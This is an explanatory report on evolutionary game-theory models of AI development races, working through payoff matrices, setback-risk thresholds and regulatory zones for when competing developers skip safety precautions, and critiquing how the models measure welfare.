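# Can personal risk of setback deter developers from skipping AI safety precautions?

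## What it means for a developer to risk a setback

Typical safety precautions for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are tests before release, reviews by outsiders, and limits on what a system may do while engineers are still studying it. These take money and time. A developer that skips them moves faster but runs a higher risk of an accident. The developer itself bears part of the damage from an accident, because it can lose customers, have to withdraw the product, and see years of work lose their value. Researchers who model technology races call this a personal setback. "Personal" means that the developer bears the loss as an organisation, whatever happens to its managers.

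The prospect of a setback gives a developer a selfish reason to be careful. If that reason were strong enough, governments would have less need to write and enforce safety rules, at least against the kinds of accident that hurt developers as badly as anyone else. Whether it is strong enough depends on how likely the accident is, how much the developer stands to lose and, more than one might expect, whether anyone else is trying to build the same thing.

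### A developer with no rival

Take a developer that has its market to itself. For any single precaution it can compare two amounts. One is what it saves by skipping the precaution, including the sales it would otherwise lose to delay. The other is the loss it should expect from the extra danger: the added probability of an accident multiplied by what the accident would cost the developer. It skips the precaution when

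cost saved > added accident probability × developer's own loss.

Suppose a firm expects to earn $100 million from a new system. Safety tests, which cost $2 million including delay, would eliminate a 10% chance that the system fails and the firm loses the whole $100 million. Skipping the tests would save $2 million but lose $10 million on average, so the firm runs them. It would do the same for any potential loss above $20 million. But if the firm could withdraw and repair a failed system and lose only $15 million, the expected loss would be $1.5 million. That is less than the tests cost, so the firm would skip them.

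A developer acts on its own estimate of the probability of a setback. In their 2019 research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts expected risk-taking teams to underestimate the danger and therefore break safety requirements more often. With $100 million at stake, a firm that puts the chance of failure at 1% when it is really 10% expects to lose only $1 million, so it drops the tests. The rule also treats a 10% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million. A firm that fears bankruptcy would pay more than $10 million to avoid that risk.

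### What a rival changes

Now suppose a second, identical firm is building the same system. Whichever firm launches first takes the whole $100 million market, and if they launch together they split it. The tests delay launch, so a firm that skips them launches before one that runs them. Assume also that the slower firm gets nothing even if the faster one's system later fails, because customers then give up on the product.

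If the rival tests, the first firm can also test and take half the market, which leaves it $48 million after the cost of testing. If it skips its tests instead, it launches first and takes the whole market, with a one-in-ten chance of losing it again, for an average of $90 million. If the rival skips its tests, the first firm loses $2 million by testing, because the market is already taken when it launches, but averages $45 million by skipping. Skipping therefore pays better whatever the rival does. The firm tested when it was alone, but now both firms skip their tests, and each expects $45 million instead of the $48 million they would have had if both had tested.

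The accident is as likely and as ruinous as before, but care now costs $2 million plus a large share of the market, instead of $2 million alone. To keep a firm careful against a careful rival, the chance of a setback would have to exceed 52%, since only then is a gamble on $100 million worth less than a sure $48 million. Against a careless rival, no chance of a setback would be high enough, because the careful firm is certain to earn nothing and still pay for its tests. This last result depends heavily on the assumption about customers. If they turned to the careful firm after the rival's failure, care would pay off when the danger was greatest.

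Real AI races differ in their competitors and goals. Some of the researchers behind the main race model wrote in The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* that there are hundreds of races, some between companies and some between countries, with goals ranging from digital marketing to military hardware. A developer's position within a race may also matter. In the 2019 agenda, Han and colleagues conjectured that a strong team might spend more on safety to secure its winnings, while a weak one might weaken its precautions to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support, as it points to the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind as sources of unsafe choices.

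### Whose loss enters the calculation

So far the accident has hurt only the firm that caused it. Many accidents also hurt people who neither built nor bought the system, and this report calls that damage external harm. In the earlier example of the firm with no rival, the milder failure costs the firm $15 million. If the same failure also does $400 million of damage to the public, anyone who counted everybody's losses would run the tests, since spending $2 million would prevent an expected loss of $41.5 million. The firm still skips them because it compares the $2 million only with its own expected loss of $1.5 million.

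Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can turn some of the external harm into a cost to the developer. If the victims can sue and collect $30 million, the firm's own loss rises from $15 million to $45 million. Its expected loss rises to $4.5 million, so it runs the tests. The threat of these claims is enough to change the firm's decision even though the victims would recover less than a tenth of their damage.

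It was enough because the tests were cheap. Had the only way to remove the danger been a redesign costing $10 million, the firm would have refused it, although the redesign would still have been a bargain for everyone taken together. A developer that pays for a fraction of the harm buys the cheap precautions and leaves the expensive ones alone. (How large that fraction can be depends among other things on what the firm owns, since a court cannot collect more than that.)

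An accident can cause at least three kinds of loss: what the developer loses directly, what other people lose, and what the developer must pay to compensate them. One can be large while another is small. A failure that embarrasses a start-up in front of its investors can finish the company without injuring anyone, while a system that helps fraudsters may do great harm to the public and almost none to its developer. So even if AI companies have every reason to avoid losses of their own, they may have far less reason to prevent losses to others.

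### Equilibrium, risk dominance and imitation

The two rival firms got stuck in what game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, calls a Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines this as a mutual best response, in which no player has any incentive to change given what the others are doing. A concert crowd shows how such a state can be stable and still bad. When everyone is standing, a person who sits down sees only backs, so nobody sits, although they would all see as well and be more comfortable if everyone sat. Even if they all sat down, they could not easily stay seated, because the first to stand would get a better view.

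A game can have more than one equilibrium. The example has two if the chance of failure is 60% instead of 10%. If both firms test, each gets $48 million, and a firm that switched to skipping would average only $40 million, so neither switches. If both skip, each averages $20 million, and a firm that switched to testing would lose $2 million, so again neither switches. These payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the firms end up in.

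One answer is risk dominance. Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one does better on average against someone equally likely to play either. For example, two neighbours can each either turn up to carry a piano downstairs or stay at home and tidy the garage. Moving the piano is worth 10 to each of them if both turn up, but a neighbour who turns up alone gets nothing. Tidying the garage is worth 7 whatever the other does. Both turning up is an equilibrium, and so is both staying at home. But a neighbour who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 5 from turning up and 7 from staying at home, so staying at home is risk-dominant.

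The "risk" in "risk-dominant" is uncertainty about what the other player will do, not the chance of an accident. If the chance of failure is 60% and a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to test or skip, it expects to earn $23 million from testing and $30 million from skipping. Skipping is therefore risk-dominant, even though two firms that skip earn less than half of what two firms that test earn. Testing becomes risk-dominant only when the chance of failure passes about 69%.

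Evolutionary game theory gives a reason to care about the result of that coin toss. It began in biology, with John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 analysis of animal contests, and is used to study which strategies spread through a population when the successful ones multiply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "evolution" here can also mean cultural change, a shift in beliefs and norms over time. For example, if every café on a street opens at eight and one starts opening at seven, it catches the early commuters and earns more, so its neighbours copy it. Once they all open at seven, the advantage is gone and they all work an hour longer for the same customers. How well a strategy does depends on how many others already use it, which Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, treats as central to the method.

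In the race model that the rest of this report draws on most, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, give the copying an exact form. A developer with earnings f₁ looks at another with earnings f₂ and adopts its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))),

where β measures how closely developers attend to differences in earnings. At β = 0 they copy at random, half the time. At β = 0.1, the value in most of the paper's examples, a developer copies one that earns 10 units more about 73% of the time, and one that earns 50 units more almost always. Now and then a developer also tries out a strategy at random. Suppose that one careless developer appears among a hundred careful ones, or one careful developer among a hundred careless. Which newcomer is more likely to win over the whole population? In a large population it is the one whose strategy is risk-dominant.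 Imitation can thus carry a whole industry into the worse of two equilibria without any single developer making a mistake.

Players in this approach only have to notice and copy whoever is doing well, which is probably closer to how companies behave than working out an equilibrium. The approach fits the frontier of AI less well, because copying takes time and needs examples. The model has a population of 100 developers that meet in race after race, while a handful of companies in one decisive race would have few earlier winners to learn from. The thresholds from such a model are better read as showing which way competition pushes than as forecasting what a particular company will do.

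### Where the formal question came from

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had earlier built a game-theoretic model in which teams skimp on precautions to finish first. In their 2019 agenda, Han and colleagues objected that it left out how teams adapt to one another over time and did not examine whether rewards or punishments could make them more careful. They proposed evolutionary models to address both points. They considered AI unusual because the danger is "more individualised" than in models of climate change, where everybody suffers if the group misses its target. In an AI race, they argued, the team that ignores safety too often is the one whose product is likely to fail. They also contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, since a nuclear power is generally not in direct danger from its own arsenal.

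The agenda was not consistent about who loses in a disaster. One passage describes a disaster in which all the teams lose the race. In the preliminary model at the end, only the winning team loses its benefits, and only after it has finished the race. Even that model gave a discouraging result, because a larger prize widened the range of accident risks at which teams that never took precautions came to dominate.

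The group, joined by Francisco Santos as a fourth author, then built the full race model, which appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2020. Two developers race over a series of rounds. In each round, a developer plays either Safe, which costs it something, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it s times as fast. If s is 1.5, a race that takes a Safe developer 100 rounds takes an Unsafe one about 67. Both earn some income along the way, and the first to finish wins a large prize, B. Han and colleagues compare developers that are Always Safe, Always Unsafe, or Conditionally Safe, which means they start Safe and then copy the rival's previous move.

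This model made the setback explicitly personal. An Unsafe developer may lose everything it has gained in a disaster, with a probability proportional to how often it has skipped precautions. If p is the setback risk for a developer that always skips them, one that skips them half the time has a risk of p/2, and one that never skips them has none. The paper acknowledged that an accident could also hurt rivals or society at large, and it examined shared damage in a supplement, but in the main model only the careless developer is harmed.

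The abstract of the journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, adds that belief in a race is enough to produce these effects, even if the race isn't real, because developers will act as though they were in one. In the model, "social welfare" means the developers' average earnings, so a result in which skipping precautions raises welfare does not account for harm to the public.

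## Payoffs of safe and unsafe development in a two-developer race

In the two-firm example, testing became the better choice against an unpredictable rival only when the chance of failure exceeded about 69%. Han and colleagues' race model gives a similar threshold of about 78%. Their model is more detailed, with developers earning money during the race and a faster developer also collecting its prize sooner.

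The race is W steps long. A Safe developer takes one step per round and finishes in W rounds, while an Unsafe developer takes s steps per round and finishes in W/s. Along the way, the two developers earn income from intermediate products, dividing a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. A Safe developer pays c per round for precautions. If the two developers finish together, each takes half of the prize B. An Unsafe developer that suffers a setback loses both its prize and its income.

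Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) made the length of the race uncertain in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a follow-up on rewards and punishments. They assumed a fixed probability after each round that another would be needed, so W became an average. The payoffs stayed the same. The main short-race examples in both papers use a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps, a market of 4 per round, precautions that cost 1 per round and a speed advantage of 1.5. The prize averages 100 per step, 25 times the market for intermediate products, which makes this a short race, one that developers run for the prize.

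The original model also includes a chance that an Unsafe developer is caught and earns nothing that round. The follow-up's basic version and the numbers below leave this out. Detection affects only the income from each round, which is a few units, so it makes almost no difference in a race this short.

### What each pairing earns

In a single round, two Safe developers split the market of 4 equally and pay 1 each for precautions, so each earns 1. Two Unsafe developers split it equally and pay nothing, so each earns 2. When a Safe developer meets an Unsafe one, the Unsafe developer's share of the market is 1.5 times as large. The Unsafe developer earns 2.4, while the Safe one gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after paying for precautions.

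The prize is much larger, and Han and colleagues divide it by the number of rounds taken to win. Two Safe developers win 5,000 each after 100 rounds, or 50 per round. Two Unsafe developers also win 5,000 each, but after about 67 rounds, or 75 per round. An Unsafe developer with a Safe rival wins the full 10,000 in about 67 rounds, or 150 per round, and the rival gets none of it.

Adding the two kinds of income, and multiplying an Unsafe developer's total by its chance of avoiding a setback, gives the average payoff per round for the developer named on the left:

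| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s+1) − c = 0.6 |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s+1)) = 152.4(1 − p) | (1 − p)(sB/(2W) + b/2) = 77(1 − p) |

If there were no danger, a developer with a Safe rival would triple its earnings by skipping precautions. Beating the rival doubles its earnings, because it takes the whole prize instead of half, and collecting the prize sooner multiplies them by another 1.5.

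What kind of game this is depends on p:

| Setback risk | Safe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.6 | 137.2 | 69.3 | Unsafe is best for each and pays more for both |
| 0.6 | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | Stag hunt |

At a setback risk of 10%, a developer earns more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, and two developers that both skip them earn more than two that both take them.

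At a 60% risk of setback, a developer still does better by skipping precautions, whatever the other does. Skipping earns it 61.0 instead of 51 if the other developer takes precautions, and 30.8 instead of 0.6 if the other skips them. But if both skip, each gets 30.8 when they could each have had 51, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer skips precautions even though it knows that doing so will probably ruin it.

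At a 90% risk of setback, a developer's best choice depends on its rival. If the rival is Safe, the developer earns 51 by taking precautions and only 15.2 by skipping them. If the rival is Unsafe, it earns 0.6 by taking precautions and 7.7 by skipping them. This is a stag hunt, like the neighbours' choice between moving the piano and tidying the garage. Skipping precautions is like tidying the garage because it yields something whatever the other developer does. Even a 90% chance of losing everything does not make precautions worthwhile against a rival that is sure to skip them, because a developer that takes them alone earns almost nothing.

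### Four thresholds

Somewhere between those three rows the best choices change, and the matrix shows where. Two Safe developers earn more than two Unsafe ones when 51 > 77(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 0.34. Round income matters so little in this race that one can drop it and keep only the prize. The condition is then

B/(2W) > (1 − p) × sB/(2W), or p > 1 − 1/s,

which gives 0.33 for a speed advantage of 1.5.

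Past that point, both developers would be better off if both were Safe, but each can still gain by switching to Unsafe. A developer with a Safe rival earns 51 if it stays Safe and 152.4(1 − p) if it switches, so all-Safe is an equilibrium only when p is above about 0.67. The formula for this threshold is 1 − 1/(2s). The 2 appears because a developer that switches wins the whole prize instead of half.

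Risk dominance asks for more. Against a rival equally likely to play either strategy, Safe does better when

51 + 0.6 > (1 − p)(152.4 + 77),

or when p is above about 0.78. Without round income this becomes 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 also has a simple origin. Against one rival of each kind, an Unsafe developer collects one whole prize and one half prize, while a Safe developer collects a single half.

Above the last threshold, all-Unsafe is no longer an equilibrium. Against an Unsafe rival, a developer earns 0.6 by taking precautions and 77(1 − p) by skipping them, so precautions are the better choice only when the setback risk p is above 0.99. A larger prize pushes this threshold closer to 1. If precautions cost more than 1.6 per round, no setback risk is high enough to make them the better choice, because a Safe developer then has a negative payoff against an Unsafe rival, while an Unsafe developer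 certain to be ruined gets zero.

Han and colleagues derive the first and third of these thresholds, 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). The second and fourth come from applying the same arithmetic to their matrix.

The first three formulas do not include the size of the prize. In this model a setback also destroys the prize, so a larger prize increases both what a developer can gain by skipping precautions and what it can lose. Once the prize is much larger than the income from each round, making it ten times larger barely changes any of these thresholds.

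A larger speed advantage raises the thresholds, but the second and third are high even when the advantage is tiny. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, the first three thresholds are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.83. If it triples the speed, they are 0.67, 0.83 and 0.89. If it makes the developer only 1% faster, the first threshold falls to about 0.01, because skipping precautions saves so little time, but the second is still about 0.50 and the third about 0.67. A developer that finishes even a moment ahead takes the entire prize, so a very small gain in speed can justify a roughly 50% risk of ruin. Small advantages would tempt developers much less in a market where the runner-up also did reasonably well.

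A setback risk high enough to deter a developer with no rival may not deter two competitors. Han and colleagues do not model a developer that is alone in its market, but its payoffs can be calculated from their quantities. It keeps the whole market and the whole prize whatever it does, so it earns 103 per round if it is Safe and 154(1 − p) if it is Unsafe. Safe therefore pays more once the setback risk passes about 33%, which is also roughly where a single owner of both competing developers would order them to be careful. If the two have separate owners, the risk has to reach 67% before safe development can sustain itself and 78% before imitation favours it.

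### Three zones, and how a population moves between them

Han and colleagues use their two thresholds to divide combinations of speed and danger into three zones. In the compliance zone, where danger is above 1 − 1/(3s), developers earn more if all are Safe, and imitation leads them to be Safe. In the innovation zone, where danger is below 1 − 1/s, they earn more if all are Unsafe, and imitation leads them to be Unsafe. In the dilemma zone, between the two thresholds (0.33 to 0.78 in the example), they would earn more if all were Safe, but imitation leads them to be Unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone. Rules would change nothing in the compliance zone and might do damage in the innovation zone.

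Simulations of 100 developers with a speed advantage of 1.5 tested the zones. At a setback risk of 0.6, inside the dilemma zone, Always Unsafe dominated the population in the long run. At 0.9, inside the compliance zone, Always Safe and Conditionally Safe dominated. These simulations assumed a 50% chance of detection in each round, but the follow-up found the same pattern without detection.

The dilemma zone contains two different games. From 0.34 to 0.67 it is a prisoner's dilemma, and once one developer in a Safe industry skips precautions, the others follow. From 0.67 to 0.78 it is a stag hunt in which imitation favours Unsafe development. At a setback risk of 0.7, a single Unsafe developer in a Safe industry earns 45.7 per round while its neighbours earn about 51, so few of them will want to copy it. Unsafe developers earn more than Safe ones only after about 19% of the industry has stopped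 taking precautions. An industry in this range that is already Safe might therefore stay that way for a long time, and a regulator would mainly have to stop defection from spreading, whereas at 0.6 it would have to prevent the first defection.

With the paper's 100 developers, its usual β of 0.1 and only the two unconditional strategies present, a lone Unsafe newcomer has about a 65% chance of taking over a Safe population under the imitation rule when the setback risk is 0.6. At 0.7 the chance falls to roughly 1 in 1,100. A lone Safe newcomer has practically no chance of taking over an Unsafe population at either level, so in the long run the population spends nearly all of its time Unsafe. But at 0.7, a population that starts Safe may stay Safe for a very long time before Unsafe takes over.

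The same reasoning works against safety when the risk of setback is high. At a risk of 0.9, the model predicts a Safe population that stays Safe. But in an industry that is already careless, the first developer to adopt precautions earns 0.6 per round while the others earn about 7.8, and Safe becomes the better-paid strategy only when around 18 developers in 100 have adopted it. A single careful newcomer gets the population past that point about once in 6,600 attempts, or about once in 60 if β is 0.01, meaning that differences in earnings have little influence on developers' choices. The finding that Safe dominates at 0.9 therefore means that reform is very hard to undo once it has happened, not that a careless industry facing a 90% chance of ruin would soon reform.

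Conditionally Safe developers answer carelessness in kind, but their presence barely moves the threshold for risk dominance, from 0.78 to 0.77. In ordinary repeated games, the threat of retaliation often keeps both sides cooperative, because a player who exploits a partner gains once and then suffers in every later round. The threat does little to deter an Unsafe developer in the race, because retaliation comes too late to change who wins. After the first round, the Unsafe developer is 1.5 steps along and its Conditionally Safe rival only one. They then move at the same speed, so the Unsafe developer keeps its half-step lead and takes the prize. Retaliating does raise the Conditionally Safe developer's own average payoff, from 0.6 to about 2 per round. Han and colleagues note in the follow-up that this result runs contrary to the usual findings on reciprocity.

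(The matrix is in fact slightly too kind to the retaliator. A Conditionally Safe developer with an Unsafe rival skips precautions in all but the first round, yet its entry in the matrix carries no setback risk. With only 2 per round at stake, correcting this would change very little.)

On the simplifying assumption that the population always settles where risk dominance points, developers who face no setback risk are all Unsafe and earn 77 per round. At a risk of 0.34 they earn 51, which they could have had for certain by taking precautions. They stay Unsafe as the risk rises further, and their average earnings fall to about 17 just below the third threshold. Just above it, they switch to Safe and earn 51 again. Over most of the scale, a higher risk lowers developers' earnings without making them more careful. A policymaker who sees AI firms suffering frequent and costly failures therefore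 cannot conclude that the firms are about to take more precautions.

### What "collectively preferred" measures

In the innovation zone, Han and colleagues describe unsafe development as the preferred collective outcome, and in the follow-up they call it "more beneficial for the whole population". They warn that rules imposed in this zone would destroy welfare. Some of the same researchers wrote in The Conversation that reluctance to regulate AI "may actually be justified", because regulation may stifle innovation. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone covers every setback risk up to one in three, which most people would not consider a low risk of ruin for a firm that rushes.

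The "population" consists of developers, since the model's welfare measure counts only their earnings. The model therefore can't settle whether society should prefer the careless outcome. In his 2023 overview, Han wrote that rules for short races should balance the speed of innovation against the risk of "negative externalities", or external harm. The boundary at 1 − 1/s leaves out both this harm and any benefits to outsiders. If the race is for a vaccine, for example, the public gains from an early finish whether or not the winner makes much money, so a measure that counted those gains might favour speed more than one based only on developers' earnings.

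A second problem remains even if only developers matter, because the case for the innovation zone depends entirely on averaging payoffs over time. Each developer wins 5,000 whether both are Safe or both are Unsafe. The Unsafe pair looks better off because the model divides their winnings by 67 rounds instead of 100, which makes the same prize count for about 50% more.

Suppose instead that developers care about what they have when the race is over. A Safe developer with a Safe rival ends with its half of the prize and 100 rounds of income at 1 each:

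5,000 + 100 = 5,100.

An Unsafe developer with an Unsafe rival ends with the same half prize and about 67 rounds of income at 2 each, provided it avoids a setback:

(1 − p)(5,000 + 133) = 5,133(1 − p).

Skipping precautions saves each developer 100 over the race, but it also ends the race a third earlier, which costs each about 67 in sales. The net gain is 33 on a total of more than 5,000, and a setback risk of 0.7% is enough to cancel it. Without round income, any setback risk above zero makes skipping precautions less profitable than taking them.

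The other thresholds need the totals for mixed pairs. An Unsafe developer with a Safe rival expects 10,160(1 − p), and the rival ends with 40 if the race stops when the winner finishes. The two ways of counting compare as follows:

| What changes at the threshold | Average per round | Total for the race |
|---|---|---|
| All-Safe pays developers more than all-Unsafe | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| All-Safe becomes an equilibrium | 0.67 | 0.50 |
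| Safe becomes risk-dominant | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| All-Unsafe stops being an equilibrium | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The innovation zone almost disappears, and the dilemma zone now runs from a setback risk of about 0.01 to 0.66. At a risk of 0.1, two careless developers did no worse than two careful ones on the per-round figures, but now they expect 4,620 each, compared with 5,100 for two careful ones. The game at this risk has become a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer with a careful rival still gains by being careless, expecting 9,144 instead of 5,100.

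Whether to compare average payoffs per round or total payoffs depends on what happens after the race. Studies of repeated games typically use averages per round. The games being compared usually last equally long, so the strategy with the higher average also has the higher total. In this model, the developers' choices determine how long the race lasts, so a strategy can have a higher average but a lower total.

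The average payoff per round would be the right measure if another race of equal value were always about to begin. Over 200 rounds, a pair of Safe developers finishes two races and a pair of Unsafe developers finishes three, so the Unsafe pair collects 50% more prizes. A company that launches one phone app after another may be in a similar position. But this reasoning also assumes that developers survive their setbacks. In the model, a setback wipes out the earnings from one race and the developer carries on. At a setback risk of 30% per race, which is inside the innovation zone, a developer has about a one-in-three chance of getting through three races without a setback. If one setback meant bankruptcy, most such developers would never collect the extra prizes that are supposed to make unsafe development worthwhile.

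For a race that happens once, the total payoff is a more accurate measure, though not exact, since money now is worth more than money later. Suppose the race takes three years if both developers play Safe and two if both play Unsafe, and developers discount future income at 10% a year. Finishing a year earlier then makes the prize worth 10% more, so all-Unsafe is worse for developers than all-Safe once the setback risk passes about 9%. For that threshold to reach the model's 33%, developers would have to discount future income at 50% a year. The "domain supremacy" that Han and colleagues describe, a lasting lead in some field of AI, sounds more like a prize won once than one of an endless series.

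In the later *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Han and Elias Fernández Domingos kept the round payoffs of 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2 but compared strategies by expected total payoff over the whole race. They also made the race end at random after a minimum of five rounds, however fast the players moved, so skipping precautions could decide who won the prize but could not bring it sooner.

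The choice of measure matters less for deterrence than for welfare. With totals, imitation begins to favour taking precautions at a setback risk of 66% instead of 78%, which is still higher than most industries would tolerate. The case for leaving careless developers alone depends much more on this choice. In a race that happens once, a setback risk of even a few per cent makes developers worse off if they all skip precautions, even before counting the harm to other people.

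## How rivals, race length and the fate of the prize move the thresholds

The thresholds of 0.34, 0.67, 0.78 and 0.99 apply to a race between two developers for a prize far larger than the income they earn on the way. In this race, a careful developer that comes second gets none of the prize, even if the winner then fails. Changing any of these assumptions moves the thresholds, some of them a long way.

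### More than two developers

Suppose that N developers enter the same short race, and ignore the small income from each round. If they all take precautions they tie, and each collects 1/N of the prize after W rounds, or B/(NW) per round. A developer that breaks ranks finishes first and takes the whole prize in W/s rounds, which is sB/W per round if it avoids a setback. It has no reason to break ranks when

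B/(NW) > (1 − p) × sB/W, or p > 1 − 1/(sN).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the threshold is 0.67 for two developers, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten. It rises because having more rivals reduces what a developer gives up by skipping precautions, while a careless developer still takes the whole prize. One of ten careful developers can expect a tenth of the prize, so skipping precautions multiplies its earnings per round by 15 if nothing goes wrong. Only a risk of a setback above 14 in 15 would deter it.

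Han and colleagues derived the risk-dominance threshold for N developers in an appendix. The test gives equal weight to every possible number of Unsafe rivals. A Safe developer gets a share of the prize only if nobody is Unsafe. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize if it is the only Unsafe one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on. These fractions add up to H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and Safe is risk-dominant when p > 1 − 1/(sNH).

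| Developers | All-Safe pays more than all-Unsafe | All-Safe is an equilibrium | Safe is risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The first column stays the same because extra developers shrink everyone's share equally, whether all are careful or all are careless. The dilemma zone therefore grows only into the compliance zone. Under Han and colleagues' formula, the compliance zone vanishes only as the number of developers approaches infinity, although they write that it "disappears" as the group grows. With five developers, it still covers setback risks above 0.94. In practice this is close to disappearing, since few firms would start a project that was 94% likely to ruin them.

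Their explanation is that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless developer, who then wins. If each rival has a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are careful is 90% with one rival but only 39% with nine. This accounts for part of the rise in the risk-dominance threshold. The equilibrium threshold rises instead because each developer's share shrinks, and it would rise even if a developer knew that all its rivals were careful. Comparing totals for the whole race instead of averages per round lowers the equilibrium threshold to 1 − 1/N for N developers, which is still 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten.

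More rivals also make it harder for one developer to start taking precautions when all the others skip them. With two developers, one that took precautions alone still earned 0.6 per round. If five developers share the same market of 4, the only careful one sells 0.57 per round and pays 1 for its precautions, so it loses money. With four or more developers, no setback risk is high enough to make it worth being the only careful one. The only careful developer among five would still lose 0.14 per round in the larger market of 6 that Han and colleagues used in some of their five-developer simulations.

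There is little experimental evidence so far on the effect of adding rivals. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play versions of the race with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, skipped precautions in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions respectively, and the newer GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rises steadily with the number of players. The researchers warn against reading a group-size effect into these figures, because adding a player also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, and they had no matching two-player races for comparison.

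The thresholds also assume that a developer either always skips precautions or never does. The rules of the race allow a developer to skip them occasionally, which is more tempting. In a race of 100 steps, a developer that skips precautions in two rounds finishes in round 99, one round ahead of its careful rivals, and takes the whole prize. Since the chance of a setback is proportional to how often it skips precautions, its risk is only about 2% of what it would be if it always skipped them. If developers can do this, all-Safe is not an equilibrium at any setback risk, with two developers or with ten. The formulas therefore apply only to developers that settle their safety policy at the start and can't relax it later, even briefly.

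### Long races

If there are again two developers, but the race is 1,000,000 steps long instead of 100, the same prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per step. The market is worth 4 per round, so developers care almost entirely about income along the way. Before any setback, that income is the same as in the short race. Two careful developers earn 1 each per round, and two careless ones earn 2 each. When only one is careless, it earns 2.4 and the careful one earns 0.6.

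The same comparisons as before give these thresholds for races of different lengths:

| Steps | All-Safe pays more than all-Unsafe | All-Safe is an equilibrium | Always Safe is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe | Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe | All-Unsafe stops being an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 2,500 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
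| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

As the race gets longer, the thresholds for Always Safe move closer together. In a short race, a developer that skips precautions takes the entire prize from its rival. In a long one, it takes only some of the rival's customers, raising its own sales from 2 to 2.4, so rivalry adds less to the temptation to skip precautions, though it still adds some. Without a rival, a developer would take precautions once its setback risk reached about 0.25, because they would cost it only a quarter of its revenue.

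The cost of precautions matters a great deal in the long race, though it hardly mattered in the short one. Two careful developers each earn 2 in revenue and spend half of it on precautions, so all-Safe pays more only when the setback risk exceeds one half. If precautions cost 5% of revenue instead, the four thresholds for Always Safe would fall to about 0.05, 0.21, 0.23 and 0.25. A policy that made safety work cheaper would therefore do far more good in a long race than in a short one, where the temptation is speed.

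Adding developers also raises the risk threshold in Han and colleagues' appendix, where the market stays the same size but each developer pays for its own precautions. Without detection, developers earn more under all-Safe than under all-Unsafe only when the setback risk exceeds Nc/b, the fraction of the market spent on precautions. With a market of 6 per round, this threshold is 0.33 for two developers and 0.83 for five. With the smaller market of 4, four careful developers would spend all their revenue on precautions.

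The Conditionally Safe column behaves differently from the others, falling from 0.77 to 0.25. In a short race, retaliation comes too late to save the prize. In a long race the prize is negligible, and a developer that starts copying its careless rival after one round gets an equal share of the market for the remaining hundreds of thousands of rounds. At a setback risk of 0.4, a single Always Unsafe developer in a Conditionally Safe industry earns about 1.21 per round, slightly more than its neighbours' 1.01. A single Conditionally Safe developer in an Always Unsafe industry earns 2.00, against its neighbours' 1.20. Each strategy does better when it is rare, but the advantage is much larger for Conditionally Safe, so it is risk-dominant.

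This reverses the dilemma in short races. Between setback risks of 0.25 and 0.50, imitation favours careful developers, although developers would earn more if they were all careless (1.20 per round instead of 1.01 at a risk of 0.4). Han and colleagues, who again count only developers' earnings, conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in this zone. They find that the zone first appears in races of around 10,000 steps, which is about the length at which the Conditionally Safe threshold drops below the threshold above which all-Safe earns more.

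The 2.00 per round that a Conditionally Safe developer earns in a careless industry depends on the published matrix giving it no setback risk, even though it copies its rival's carelessness. This hardly mattered in the short race, but in the long one the per-round earnings make up almost all of the payoff. By finishing half a step behind in a race of a million steps, the copying developer gives up a trivial prize and avoids a 40% chance of a setback.

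If it carries the same risk as its rival, it earns 1.20 instead of 2.00 at a setback risk of 0.4, which is no more than its neighbours earn, and it gains nothing from being rare. The threshold for Conditionally Safe then rises from 0.25 to about 0.50. All-Safe also starts to earn more at that point, so the reverse dilemma disappears. Han and colleagues get the same threshold by instead letting one developer's accident wipe out both. Detection can still create a reverse dilemma, because a developer that regulators catch skipping precautions earns nothing that round, and fear of this can keep developers careful even when the danger is slight.

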